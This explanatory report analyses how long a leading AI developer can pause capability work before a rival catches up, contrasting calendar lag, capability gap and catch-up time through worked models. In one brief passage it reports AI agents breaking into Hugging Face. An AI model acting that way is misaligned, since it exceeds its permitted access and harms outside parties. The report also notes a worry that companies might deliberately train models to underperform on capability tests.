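# How long a leading AI developer can pause before rivals catch up, and why the capability gap is a poor guide to it

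## A leading AI developer that stops to work on safety

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American ones include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind. In this report, the leader is the developer that is ahead at a given moment, and the follower is its closest rival. A leader can stop making its systems more capable, work on making them safe, and start again before the follower catches up. Such a pause helps only if it lasts long enough for the safety work to make progress.

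Whether to pause became a practical question in 2026. In July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published the following week by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the number of signatories at over 1,000. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

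On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had since made a modest stop of its own, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI published its own call for limits on the same day and said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

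### Why safety work needs time

Developers improve AI in steps, each model more capable than the last. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on restraint in AI development that before each step a developer has to learn enough about safety to be sure the next systems will not destroy humanity. That learning takes time. A developer that takes the next step too early does not know what it is building, and in the worst case nobody will be able to correct the mistake. AI systems may come to do most of the safety research themselves. Carlsmith considers this very important, but he points out that the amount of time they have still matters.

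Much of the work concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, listed what he would do with slower development, and Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Thomas wants far better methods for seeing what goes on inside a model, outside auditors with plenty of practice, stronger means of controlling AI systems, and thorough investigations of individual incidents. Most of this work is slow. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board. The company found out only after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

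Amodei concedes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people were already proposing one, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models show enough of the real problems to be worth studying. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Readers who find the whole danger fanciful will see no use for the extra time. Carlsmith sets that objection aside, which is reasonable because the question of how long a leader can wait arises only for people who see a reason to wait.

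### Spending a lead

A developer that is level with its rivals will probably fall behind if it stops for three months to work on safety. A developer with a lead can stop, study the systems it already has, fix the problems it finds, and resume before a rival overtakes it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind, perhaps because it thinks the next step is too dangerous for anyone to take.

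A cautious developer can use its lead to pause for safety work on its own, without a treaty, a new law or the agreement of its competitors. But because those competitors don't have to stop, the lead gives it only a fixed amount of time. Carlsmith warns that this may be very little when all the other developers are racing too, some of them to gain a lead they can use the same way.

Anthropic claims to have done something like this already. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has several times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites an example from Amodei's posts on X, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding back a release is different from a pause,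 though, because the company can go on training a better model. It then loses customers while its lead in capability holds or grows.

The six-week delay comes closer, because it puts off the training itself. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the pause, since they never saw the original date and won't see when training starts. That is fair, but the blog also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

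### When AI speeds up AI research

A head start of a few months is a modest advantage in most industries, but it may be a larger one in AI. AI systems now do part of the work of building the next AI systems, such as writing code and helping to design and run experiments. Research sped up in this way is called AI-accelerated research, and it gets faster as the systems improve.

A joiner who makes her own tools is in a similar position. Starting with poor tools, she takes eight weeks to make her first good one. With its help she makes a second in four weeks, then a third in two and a fourth in one. She works no harder than before, but each tool shortens the work on the next. When she finishes the fourth, after fifteen weeks, a neighbour who started four weeks later and works in exactly the same way has finished one tool and is still making the second.

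AI companies are some way from having tools that halve the work each time, but AI already speeds up their work. Claude writes more than 80% of the code in Anthropic's own systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an unfriendly write-up of Amodei's November essay. That share is a poor measure of speed because much of research is not coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a better indication. It found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, a stage called full recursive self-improvement, but that it may be able to soon.

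Forecasts of what happens then differ enormously. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, expects at least one advance every 24 hours as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. Such an advance used to take three to six months. If he is right, a developer three months ahead would be about ninety such advances ahead. The figure deserves little trust, because Hammond bases it partly on extrapolating from past release dates and himself doubts that a daily release would make sense. His other observation is more reliable. When people did all the research, it was slow enough that others had time between models to test the last one and prepare for the next. Faster research will remove that time unless someone decides to preserve it.

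### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

In a full pause, the leader stops raising the capability of its best models, including those it hasn't released. Unreleased models matter because a developer can use them to speed up its own research long before releasing them. AI Futures Project lists this kind of temporary halt as the simplest option open to the US government. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. They could then train no frontier models, but they could still stockpile data for later and find cheaper ways to run their current models.

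Customers would notice little, and revenue would continue. Safety research, the purpose of the pause, would also continue, but it needs computing power. AI Futures Project would therefore like to reserve a share of computing power for it, but admits that a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, because most projects do some of both. A pause in training does not cancel the chips on order or the data centres under construction, so the leader may resume with more computing capacity than it had when it stopped.

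Anthropic's delay was partial by this standard. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued inside the company, which Amodei says will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the delay.

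Most people who called for action in 2026 asked for something milder than a pause. Daniel Eth, another commentator in Mowshowitz's collection, compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can switch the engine off. Amodei favors pacing and calls an outright pause of AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable, and he wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A leader that slows down also uses up its lead, but more gradually, so a pause is the simpler case to reason about.

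### A company's lead and a country's lead

"Leader" can mean a company ahead of other companies or a country ahead of other countries, and the two leads differ in size. Amodei says American companies are usually a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his essay, he also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead in capability at about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. These are all informed judgements by people with a stake in the matter. The size of the lead also depends heavily on what one counts. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic described the democracies as well ahead in computing power but Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models.

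Suppose an American company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If the company stops alone, the lead that matters is the three months over its American rival. If a law stops all American companies together, it is the eight months over the Chinese developer. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about a national pause of this kind, because a national government can bind every company on its territory. No body has comparable authority over both the United States and China.

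The rivalry with China is also the standard objection to stopping at all. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, as quoted by Axios. Amodei accepts part of the premise. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would support a slowdown only if it did not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises him as replying that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

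In his remark, Bessent treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but Carlsmith doubts that it is. Carlsmith imagines two countries that can each rush to build AI far beyond human ability or hold back. If either rushes, the risk of extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which country gets there first; if both hold back, it is 10%. Each then has reason to rush if the other does, and may have good reason to hold back if the other does. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith does not claim that real governments see their choice this way. It is still prudent for a leader to plan as if the follower will keep going.

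### How long can the leader wait?

At the end of the fifteenth week, the first joiner's neighbour is still four weeks behind, but the gap between them has grown to three tools. It was one tool when the first joiner finished her first. If the first joiner stops now, the neighbour has three tools to finish before she catches up, and she can work only as fast as her own workshop allows.

A leading AI developer that is considering a pause can measure its lead in months or by how much more its systems can do than the follower's. After a period of AI-accelerated research, the lead may be only a few months even though the capability gap is huge. The follower has to close the whole gap to catch up, but it does so at its own speed, regardless of how fast the leader was moving before the pause. The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show how long the leader can pause.

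## Calendar lag, capability gap and catch-up time

Calendar lag is the time since the leader was as capable as the follower is now. If the follower's best model on 1 September is as capable as the leader's best model was on 1 March, the calendar lag is six months. Anyone with dated test results for both developers can work it out, at least for the models that the developers let outsiders test.

The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on some scale of capability at one moment. If the leader's best model scores 150 points on 1 September and the follower's scores 140, the gap is 10 points.

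Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If the leader stops on 1 September and the follower draws level a year later, the catch-up time is 12 months. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), defines it from the leader's side, as the number of months the leader could halt and still be ahead. A leader considering a pause needs this figure, but it is the hardest of the three to get. The calendar lag and the capability gap describe the present, while catch-up time depends on what the follower does after the leader stops, so the leader can only forecast it when deciding whether to pause.

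### What writers mean by a lead

People call all three quantities a "lead". Saying that a company is months ahead can mean that its rivals are where it was months ago, or that they need months to catch up. The difference rarely matters in ordinary conversation, but it can amount to half a year during a pause.

AI Futures Project distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. Its estimate that the United States leads China by four to eight months, which it calls a "raw capabilities lead", is a calendar lag, while its estimate of a year is a catch-up time. Gan distinguishes the gap, the lag, the catch-up time and "keeping the lead", which means that the leader stays ahead at every moment until it reaches the top of the capability scale. A leader either meets this last condition or fails it, and the condition matters mainly for a leader that slows down without stopping.

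*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, uses "lead" differently, to mean the number of months a regulator can let a developer run behind its full-speed schedule. Gan sets this at 12, following AI Futures Project's figure for catch-up time. The same passage also uses "lead" for the group's calendar lag, so readers who take the two figures as estimates of the same thing will think the paper contradicts itself.

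In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a fairly gradual takeoff of AI could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an edge to take over the world. He assumed that a project that began 0.3 to three years ahead had a reasonable chance of staying that far ahead for several years. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in the number of ideas a project keeps to itself, which is a capability gap, with a lead in clock time. He still thought such an advantage was possible, but no longer believed his reasoning supported it.

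### How the three quantities come apart

Kokotajlo begins his correction with two projects that keep all their discoveries secret. He compares them to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As with the two joiners, the gap widens while the lag stays at three seconds.

The reverse happens when outside discoveries speed up both projects. Suppose the leading project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If each project gains 30 ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If published research then raises both rates to 300 ideas a year, the lag soon falls to less than four months, even though the gap is still 90 ideas. (The yearly rates are invented for illustration.) Kokotajlo concludes that leads in clock time shrink automatically as general progress speeds up, unless the leading project produces a large part of that progress itself.

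He defines a clock-time lead as the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Strictly, that is a catch-up time, while the three seconds between the cars are a lag. Mixing up the two doesn't affect the example, because the cars are identical and the second covers each stretch as fast as the first did, which makes the two times equal. Real followers can be slower or faster than the leader was, so for them the two times can differ.

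Gan describes a case in which the capability gap stays the same, the calendar lag grows and the catch-up time shrinks. Two countries six months apart agree to pause at the same moment. Neither improves its models, but both go on installing chips. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would catch up in 12 months. With the extra computing power, it would need only 8.6 months if it waited a year before cheating, and 5.7 if it waited two. Over the same period, the time since the leader was at the follower's level would grow from six months to 18 after one year and 30 after two. An observer who took a longer lag to mean a safer lead would think the leader was becoming more secure, although the time it had to react would have fallen by about half after two years.

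Calendar lag is also misleading when only the leader pauses. The day before the follower catches up, it is almost as capable as the leader has been since the pause began, so its lag is about as long as the pause. The lag then drops to zero within a day. It is useful to know the lag when the leader stops, but afterwards it doesn't show that the follower is close.

Catch-up time can also differ between two followers that have the same lag and the same capability gap on the day the leader stops. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. If that follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, it needs 4.4 months.

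### The speed ratio

The lag and the catch-up time are both times for crossing the same stretch of capability. The stretch runs from the follower's present level up to the level at which the leader stops. The leader crossed it in the months before the pause, and the follower has to cross it in the months after. Distance is average speed multiplied by time, so there are two ways to write the gap:

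capability gap = leader's average speed over the lag × calendar lag

capability gap = follower's average speed during catch-up × catch-up time

The left-hand sides are the same, so the right-hand sides must be equal. Dividing by the follower's speed gives:

**catch-up time = calendar lag × (leader's past average speed ÷ follower's coming average speed)**

A follower that crosses the capability gap as fast as the leader did needs exactly its calendar lag to catch up. At half the leader's speed it needs twice the lag, and at double the speed it needs half. This follows from the definitions, so it holds whatever one believes about AI.

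By this formula, AI Futures Project's estimates of China's lag and catch-up time are consistent only if China crosses the capability gap at between a third and two thirds of the United States' average speed across it. Gan takes the middle of the lag range, six months, which makes China half as fast. Someone who thinks China would take more or less than a year to catch up with a halted United States must disagree about either the lag or the speed ratio. Most of the uncertainty is in the ratio, since much of the follower's speed may come from the leader's own work.

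The size of the capability gap cancels out of the formula because a larger gap takes both developers longer to cross. The formula depends instead on how fast each developer crosses the gap.

### A model of accelerating research

How large the capability gap can become at a fixed lag depends on how the leader's capability grows over time. Gan models the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability is an index, F, that is 0 at the start and 1 at the end.

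In the model, the speed of progress is the product of two factors. One is research capacity, which is the computing power used for research, adjusted for diminishing returns. Total computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed the leader puts half of it into making models more capable. Quadrupling that computing power only doubles research capacity, so research capacity doubles every 12 months.

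The other is research productivity, or how much a developer gets out of that capacity. Because AI accelerates the research, productivity rises with capability. Gan assumes that, with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the start.

At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. In that time research capacity grows 2.8-fold and productivity tenfold, so progress becomes 28 times faster. Gan describes capability as rising slowly for a year and then accelerating. The leader takes about 15 months to get through the lower half of the index and about three months to get through the upper half.

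In symbols, the speed of progress in month t is b × e^(gt) × e^(rF). The starting speed b is 0.012348 index points a month. The growth rate of research capacity is g = ln 2/12, which is a doubling every 12 months. The effect of capability on research is r = ln 10, which is the tenfold rise. To get from the speed to the path, put everything that contains F on one side and everything that contains t on the other, then add up both sides from the start of the period:

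(1 − e^(−rF)) / r = (b/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Rearranged, this is the leader's full-speed path:

**e^(−rF) = 1 − (r b/g)(e^(gt) − 1)**

In the formula, the constant r b/g is about 0.492. After 12 months research capacity has doubled, so e^(gt) is 2 and the right-hand side of the equation is 1 − 0.492, or 0.508, which gives F = 0.29. After 18 months the right-hand side is 0.1, which gives F = 1.

Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, so they are not an estimate of what will happen. The 18 months come from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff. Gan then chose the starting speed to fit that figure. The growth of computing power, the diminishing returns and the tenfold effect are assumptions. Gan also reports AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch, which have medians of nine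 to 18 months. Their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so the forecasters allow for a takeoff many times slower. The model's narrower use is to show how the lag and the gap are related when research accelerates.

### One lag, many gaps

The table gives the gap, calculated here from Gan's equation, at five moments of the takeoff period for a follower that traces the leader's path exactly six months behind.

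| Leader's month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Leader's average speed over the lag (index points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 0.294 | 0.099 | 0.195 | 0.033 |
| 15 | 0.493 | 0.178 | 0.315 | 0.053 |
| 18 | 1.000 | 0.294 | 0.706 | 0.118 |

The follower has not yet fully automated coding when the leader has, so Gan extends the index below zero and gives the follower a negative first value.

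The lag is six months in every row, but the last gap is twelve times the first. At month 0 the two developers have fairly similar systems. At month 18 the leader has AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, while the follower has covered less than a third of the index. The lag hasn't changed, but someone who compared only the systems would think the follower had fallen hopelessly behind.

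A shorter lag can go with a wider gap. By the same equation, a follower three months behind at month 18 would have a gap of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for a follower six months behind at month 15.

The lag also changes greatly if the gap is held constant. A gap of 0.058 corresponds to a lag of six months at month 0, the beginning of the takeoff period, but only about five and a half days at month 18, the end. A regulator who wanted American developers to stay a fixed number of index points ahead of China would therefore be asking for a much shorter lead in time at the end of the period than at the beginning.

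The twelvefold range depends on Gan's assumptions. If a slower takeoff stretches the period to 36 months and the other assumptions stay the same, the range widens to about 38-fold. Progress is then slower at the start, so a six-month lag begins as a very small gap, and research capacity has longer to grow before the end.

The table also shows why the speed ratio has to be calculated from average speeds over the whole stretch. At month 18 the leader is moving at 0.35 index points a month, three times its average over the previous six months, and the follower at 0.049. Dividing the gap of 0.71 by the leader's speed would give a lag of two months, and dividing it by the follower's would give 14.5. The actual lag is six months, and a follower that stayed on the leader's path would also need six months to catch up.

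Gan's own shortcut has a milder form of this weakness. For constant speeds, Gan calculates the raw lead by dividing the gap by the follower's speed on the day the leader stops. In the accelerating scenario at month 0, this gives 7.7 months, but the calendar lag is six months. The difference is small because research has barely begun to accelerate. It would be serious late in the takeoff period, when people are most likely to want a quick estimate.

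### Why the size of a gap depends on the scale

Capability has no natural unit, so the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose the follower's best system can complete tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and the leader's can complete tasks that take eight. Some time later the figures are 40 and 80 hours. The gap has grown tenfold in hours but is unchanged in doublings, because the leader is one doubling ahead both times. On a benchmark where both systems now answer nearly every question correctly, the gap may have shrunk. Measuring how much more computing power the follower would need to match the leader's system with the follower's own methods would give yet another answer.

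Gan's index is one of many possible scales for the capability gap. Every 0.1 step on it makes research about 26% faster. On this index, the gap corresponding to a six-month lag grows twelvefold over the takeoff period. Calculations from the same equation give different results on other scales. The gap grows 64-fold if the scale is the speed-up itself, which runs from 1 at the start of the period to 10 at the end. It grows only 2.8-fold if the scale is the total research capacity that a developer on this path has used so far. The leader and the follower do the same things on the same dates in all three cases, so the growth in the gap depends partly on the choice of scale.

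The calendar lag avoids this problem. It is the time since the leader's score equalled the follower's present score, and stretching or squeezing the scale changes both scores in the same way, so they are still equal on the same date. Catch-up time avoids it too, because the follower reaches the leader's old level on the same day on any scale that ranks systems in the same order. The two average speeds in the formula change with the scale, but their ratio stays the same because both developers cross the same stretch.

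The condition that tests rank systems in the same order is hard to meet in practice. When both developers' models get nearly perfect scores on a test, it no longer shows which model is better, and the lag seems to vanish. Different tests may also put different developers ahead. A follower could have different lags for different abilities, such as three months in writing software and a year in designing experiments. For a pause, the lag in the abilities that speed up AI research probably matters most, because they affect how fast the follower can progress next.

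AI Futures Project wants the US government to track frontier capability with a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Some of the tests would be private so that companies could not prepare for them, and auditors would also test unreleased models. The group worries that a company might deliberately train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid stricter limits. If the leader did this, the capability gap and the calendar lag would both appear smaller than they were, and changing the scale would not correct the error.

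## Does a wider gap take longer to close?

There is a simple argument that acceleration gives a pausing leader extra time. When AI speeds up research, a short lag turns into a wide capability gap. After the leader pauses, the rival has to cover that gap at its own slower speed, so it will need longer than the lag to catch up.

Gan's model of the takeoff period makes the argument look strong. Suppose the leader pauses at month 15 and the follower is on the same path, six months behind. The gap is then 0.32 index points. By Gan's equation, the leader is advancing at 0.091 points a month when it pauses, and the follower at 0.031, about a third as fast. If the follower kept to that speed, it would need ten months to close the gap, four more than the original lag. The extra four months would come simply from research having accelerated before the leader paused. A developer that believed this would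 have a reason to race for longer before pausing.

### Does accelerated research widen the gap?

In Gan's model, a wider gap takes longer to close, but the real effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. IFP, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026. It found good evidence that AI is doing more of AI research, and cited a simple forecast by METR in which AI automates over 99% of the tasks by 2032. It found much less evidence that capability is improving faster as a result. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models above the earlier trend, but independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration.

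IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only continue the present trend. Developers could run short of data, or progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. A six-month lag would then mean about the same capability gap each year, and a leader could not count on a widening gap for extra time.

If research does accelerate, a project can pull away without discovering more than everyone else combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use the published discoveries, so the one with the most secrets is ahead. If projects also make discoveries faster the more they know, the gap between the leader and the runner-up grows quickly.

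Kokotajlo expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in such a period and keep their innovations to themselves. He thought they could do so for years, since faster research would not make people leak or spy ten or a hundred times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

### The rival's speed after the halt

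By definition, the rival closes the gap at its own speed, but that speed changes as it advances. It builds better systems and uses them in its research, and the systems it has yet to build include the tools that made the leader fast. The figure of ten months came from wrongly assuming that the rival would keep the speed it had on the day of the halt.

The two joiners show the effect. When the first joiner stops at the end of the fifteenth week, her neighbour has three tools left to finish. If each tool still took the neighbour four weeks, she would need nine more weeks, including one to finish the tool on her bench. But she finishes that tool in the sixteenth week, uses it to make the next in two weeks, and makes the last in one. She catches up after four weeks, which is how far behind she started.

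When the two developers are compared on the same date, the follower is slower because it is at a lower level and has weaker tools. But catch-up time depends on the ratio of their speeds over the same stretch of capability, which they cross at different dates. In the example, the follower has to climb from 0.18 to 0.49 on the index. The leader's speed at 0.49 on the day it stopped is a poor guide to how long that will take. The follower needs extra time only if it is slower between 0.18 and 0.49 than the leader was over the same range.

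The main objection to the argument for extra time is that a rival reaching the same capability levels gets the same research tools, and speeds up as the leader did.

Some evidence suggests that developers improve faster where they are further behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares how far each developer trailed its best rival in a category of tasks with how much its next model improved there. For every extra point of gap, the improvement was about 0.48 points larger, and measurement noise alone does not seem to explain the pattern. Better research tools could be one cause, but developers may also copy their rivals or find the first improvements in a weak category easy to make.

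### The research work between two levels

The objection can be put exactly. Speed in Gan's model is research productivity times research capacity:

dF/dt = p(F) × C(t)

Here p(F) is the productivity that models of capability F provide, and C(t) is the capacity in month t. Capability goes on one side and time on the other, as in the calculation of the leader's path:

dF / p(F) = C(t) dt

The same step works for a follower. Adding up both sides over the climb from the follower's level F₁ to the leader's level F₂ gives the research work between them:

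**research work = ∫ dF / p(F), from F₁ to F₂ = ∫ C(t) dt, over the months the climb takes**

The left-hand integral doesn't depend on dates or on the developer's resources. The work between two levels is therefore the same for both developers, whenever they do it, provided that models of the same capability make them equally productive. The right-hand integral adds up the research capacity a developer applies over time, so a developer with twice the capacity does the same work in half the time.

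In Gan's model, p(F) is 10^F, so the work comes to (10^(−F₁) − 10^(−F₂)) / ln 10. With F₁ = 0.178 and F₂ = 0.493, this is 0.149. At the leader's month-0 capacity of 0.012348, this work would take 12.1 months. The leader had about twice that capacity between months 9 and 15, so it finished the work in six months.

A follower that has stayed a constant six months behind the leader through its own research must have had, on every date, the research capacity the leader had six months earlier. If its capacity keeps growing along the same path after the leader halts, it will have in the next six months what the leader had in the last six, and will do the same work in the same time. It will therefore catch up in exactly six months, however wide the capability gap is.

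The result doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up research. Models at the top of the index could make research ten or a thousand times as fast, and the follower would still need six months. The result also holds if good ideas become harder to find as capability rises. That would lower p(F) at the higher levels, but both developers would have to pass through those levels.

If the leader stops at month 0, the gap is 0.058, and closing it takes as much work as the leader could do in 5.1 months at its starting capacity. If the leader stops at month 15, the gap is 5.4 times as wide but takes only 2.4 times as much work to close, because better tools reduce the work each step takes. By then the follower's research capacity has also grown 2.4-fold, so it closes the wider gap in about the same time.

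### Five followers

The table gives catch-up times for five followers, calculated here from Gan's equation. Each is six months behind when the leader pauses, and none uses the leader's work after that. "Tools" are the AI systems a follower uses in its own research.

| Research capacity, compared with the leader's | Research tools | Catch-up time if the leader halts at month 15 (gap 0.32) | Catch-up time if the leader halts at month 0 (gap 0.06) |
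|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Improve as the follower climbs | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 0.71 | Improve as the follower climbs | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.71 | Frozen at the follower's level on the day of the halt | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
| 0.71 | Frozen at the leader's month-0 level | 10.9 months | does not apply |
| 0.131 | Improve as the follower climbs | 20.3 months | 20.3 months |

The fourth row has no second figure because a follower six months behind has not yet reached the month-0 level at month 0.

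For a follower whose tools improve, setting its research work equal to the work the leader did in its last six months gives the catch-up time T in months:

2^(T/12) = 1 + (1 − 2^(−6/12)) / c

Here c is the follower's capacity as a fraction of the leader's. With equal capacity, the right-hand side is 1.293 and T is 4.4 months. The equation no longer contains the date of the halt or the width of the gap, so the figures in those rows are the same for either halt. Gan's own results for a halt at month 0 include the same 4.4 and 6.0 months.

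A wider gap does take longer to close when the follower's tools are frozen, because its productivity stays fixed and the work required is the gap divided by that productivity. A follower stuck with tools at its own level of 0.178 is 1.5 times as productive as a developer at month 0, but it never gets the further speed-up that the leader got on the way to 0.493. The same freeze delays the follower by about ten days after a halt at month 0 and by nearly two months after a halt at month 15.

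A follower with equal research capacity catches up in less time than its lag because it has more chips at each capability level than the leader had at that level. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes the same advantage for a developer that starts a year late. Total computing power quadruples in a year in the paper's model, so the late developer can reproduce the leader's full-speed path with an eighth of its own computing power, while the leader needed half of its own. An American company that pauses alone may face a rival with equal research capacity. By the same equation, such a rival three months behind would catch up in 2.6 months.

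In the model, research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so a capacity of 0.71 corresponds to half the leader's computing power for research, and a capacity of 0.131 to less than 2%. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research capacity is 0.131. It could never have held a six-month lag on its own, and stayed close by drawing on the leader's work. Its capacity is less than a fifth of 0.71, but it takes only 3.4 times as long to close the gap as a follower with a capacity of 0.71, because its stock of chips keeps growing while it catches up.

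### What could keep a rival slow

A shortage of computing power is the most plausible reason a rival would be slower than the leader was at the same level of capability. A developer needs chips to run automated researchers and to test their ideas. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods, and this cycle tightens as models do more of the research.

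The paper cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With square-root returns, a Chinese follower would then have 0.30 of the leader's research capacity. If it were six months behind, it would need just under 12 months to catch up by its own research (calculated here). This figure is only a rough guide because it treats each country as one developer that puts the same share of its chips into research, and it assumes the restrictions work.

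Export controls on chips don't fully work at present. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use smuggled American chips and rent data centres abroad. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but the smuggling and renting it describes are a reason not to rely on China's official chip supply when estimating how fast a Chinese rival would move.

Cutting off new chips also takes time to have an effect. The follower with 0.71 of the leader's capacity already has most of the chips it needs to close a six-month lag in its data centres. If it received no more from the day of the halt, it would catch up in 7.2 months instead of 6.0. Halving its existing computing power would raise the figure to 8.0 months.

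A rival's shortage of chips could make acceleration itself work in the leader's favour. Gan assumes that models of a given capability multiply every developer's research speed by the same factor. But a rival's factor might be smaller if it had only enough chips to run a few automated researchers. The two developers would then have different p(F) at the same level, and the more of the gap came from AI doing research, the longer it could take to close. The size of this effect would depend on how much of the work needs many copies of a model rather than a few good ones.

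Two rivals with the same overall score can also have different research abilities. IFP divides the skills AI needs for research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running. It considers the evidence of rapid improvement clearer for engineering. A follower whose models write excellent code but choose poor experiments would be less productive than the leader was at the same score, so it could take longer than its lag to catch up.

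Frozen tools are harder to arrange. A developer can normally start using a better model the day it finishes training, so a freeze would need a rule. AI Futures Project proposes a rule close to a freeze, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Auditors would have to examine what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project expects the rule to slow progress most at high levels of capability and in fast takeoffs, which makes sense because nine-month-old tools would then be much worse than new ones.

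If the leader halts at month 15 and a nine-month rule applies from that day to the follower with 0.71 of the leader's capacity, catch-up would take about 9.3 months instead of 6.0 (calculated here). A US law could give an American leader that extra time against American rivals, but not against Chinese developers, who could go on using their newest models.

### When the rival uses the leader's tools

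The leader can also keep its best models to itself. IFP points out that if a company automates its research, the gap between the models it uses internally and those it sells could grow. If the leader sells its best model, a rival can use it for research long before the rival could build one as good. Withholding the model prevents this, though the rival can still improve the tools it builds for itself.

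Anthropic says Chinese laboratories already use American models for AI research. It distinguishes this from distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on another model's outputs. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario for 2028, access to American models for this research helps Chinese developers come close to parity.

Gan's equation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose the follower with 0.71 of the leader's capacity can use the leader's halted model for all its research from the first day. After a halt at month 15 it catches up in 4.3 months instead of 6.0. After a halt at month 0, when the leader's model is only slightly better than its own, it needs 5.7 months. The wider gap now shortens the catch-up time, because it makes the borrowed tools so much better than the follower's own. With equal research capacity and the leader's model, catch-up after the month-15 halt takes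 3.1 months. (All four figures are calculated here.)

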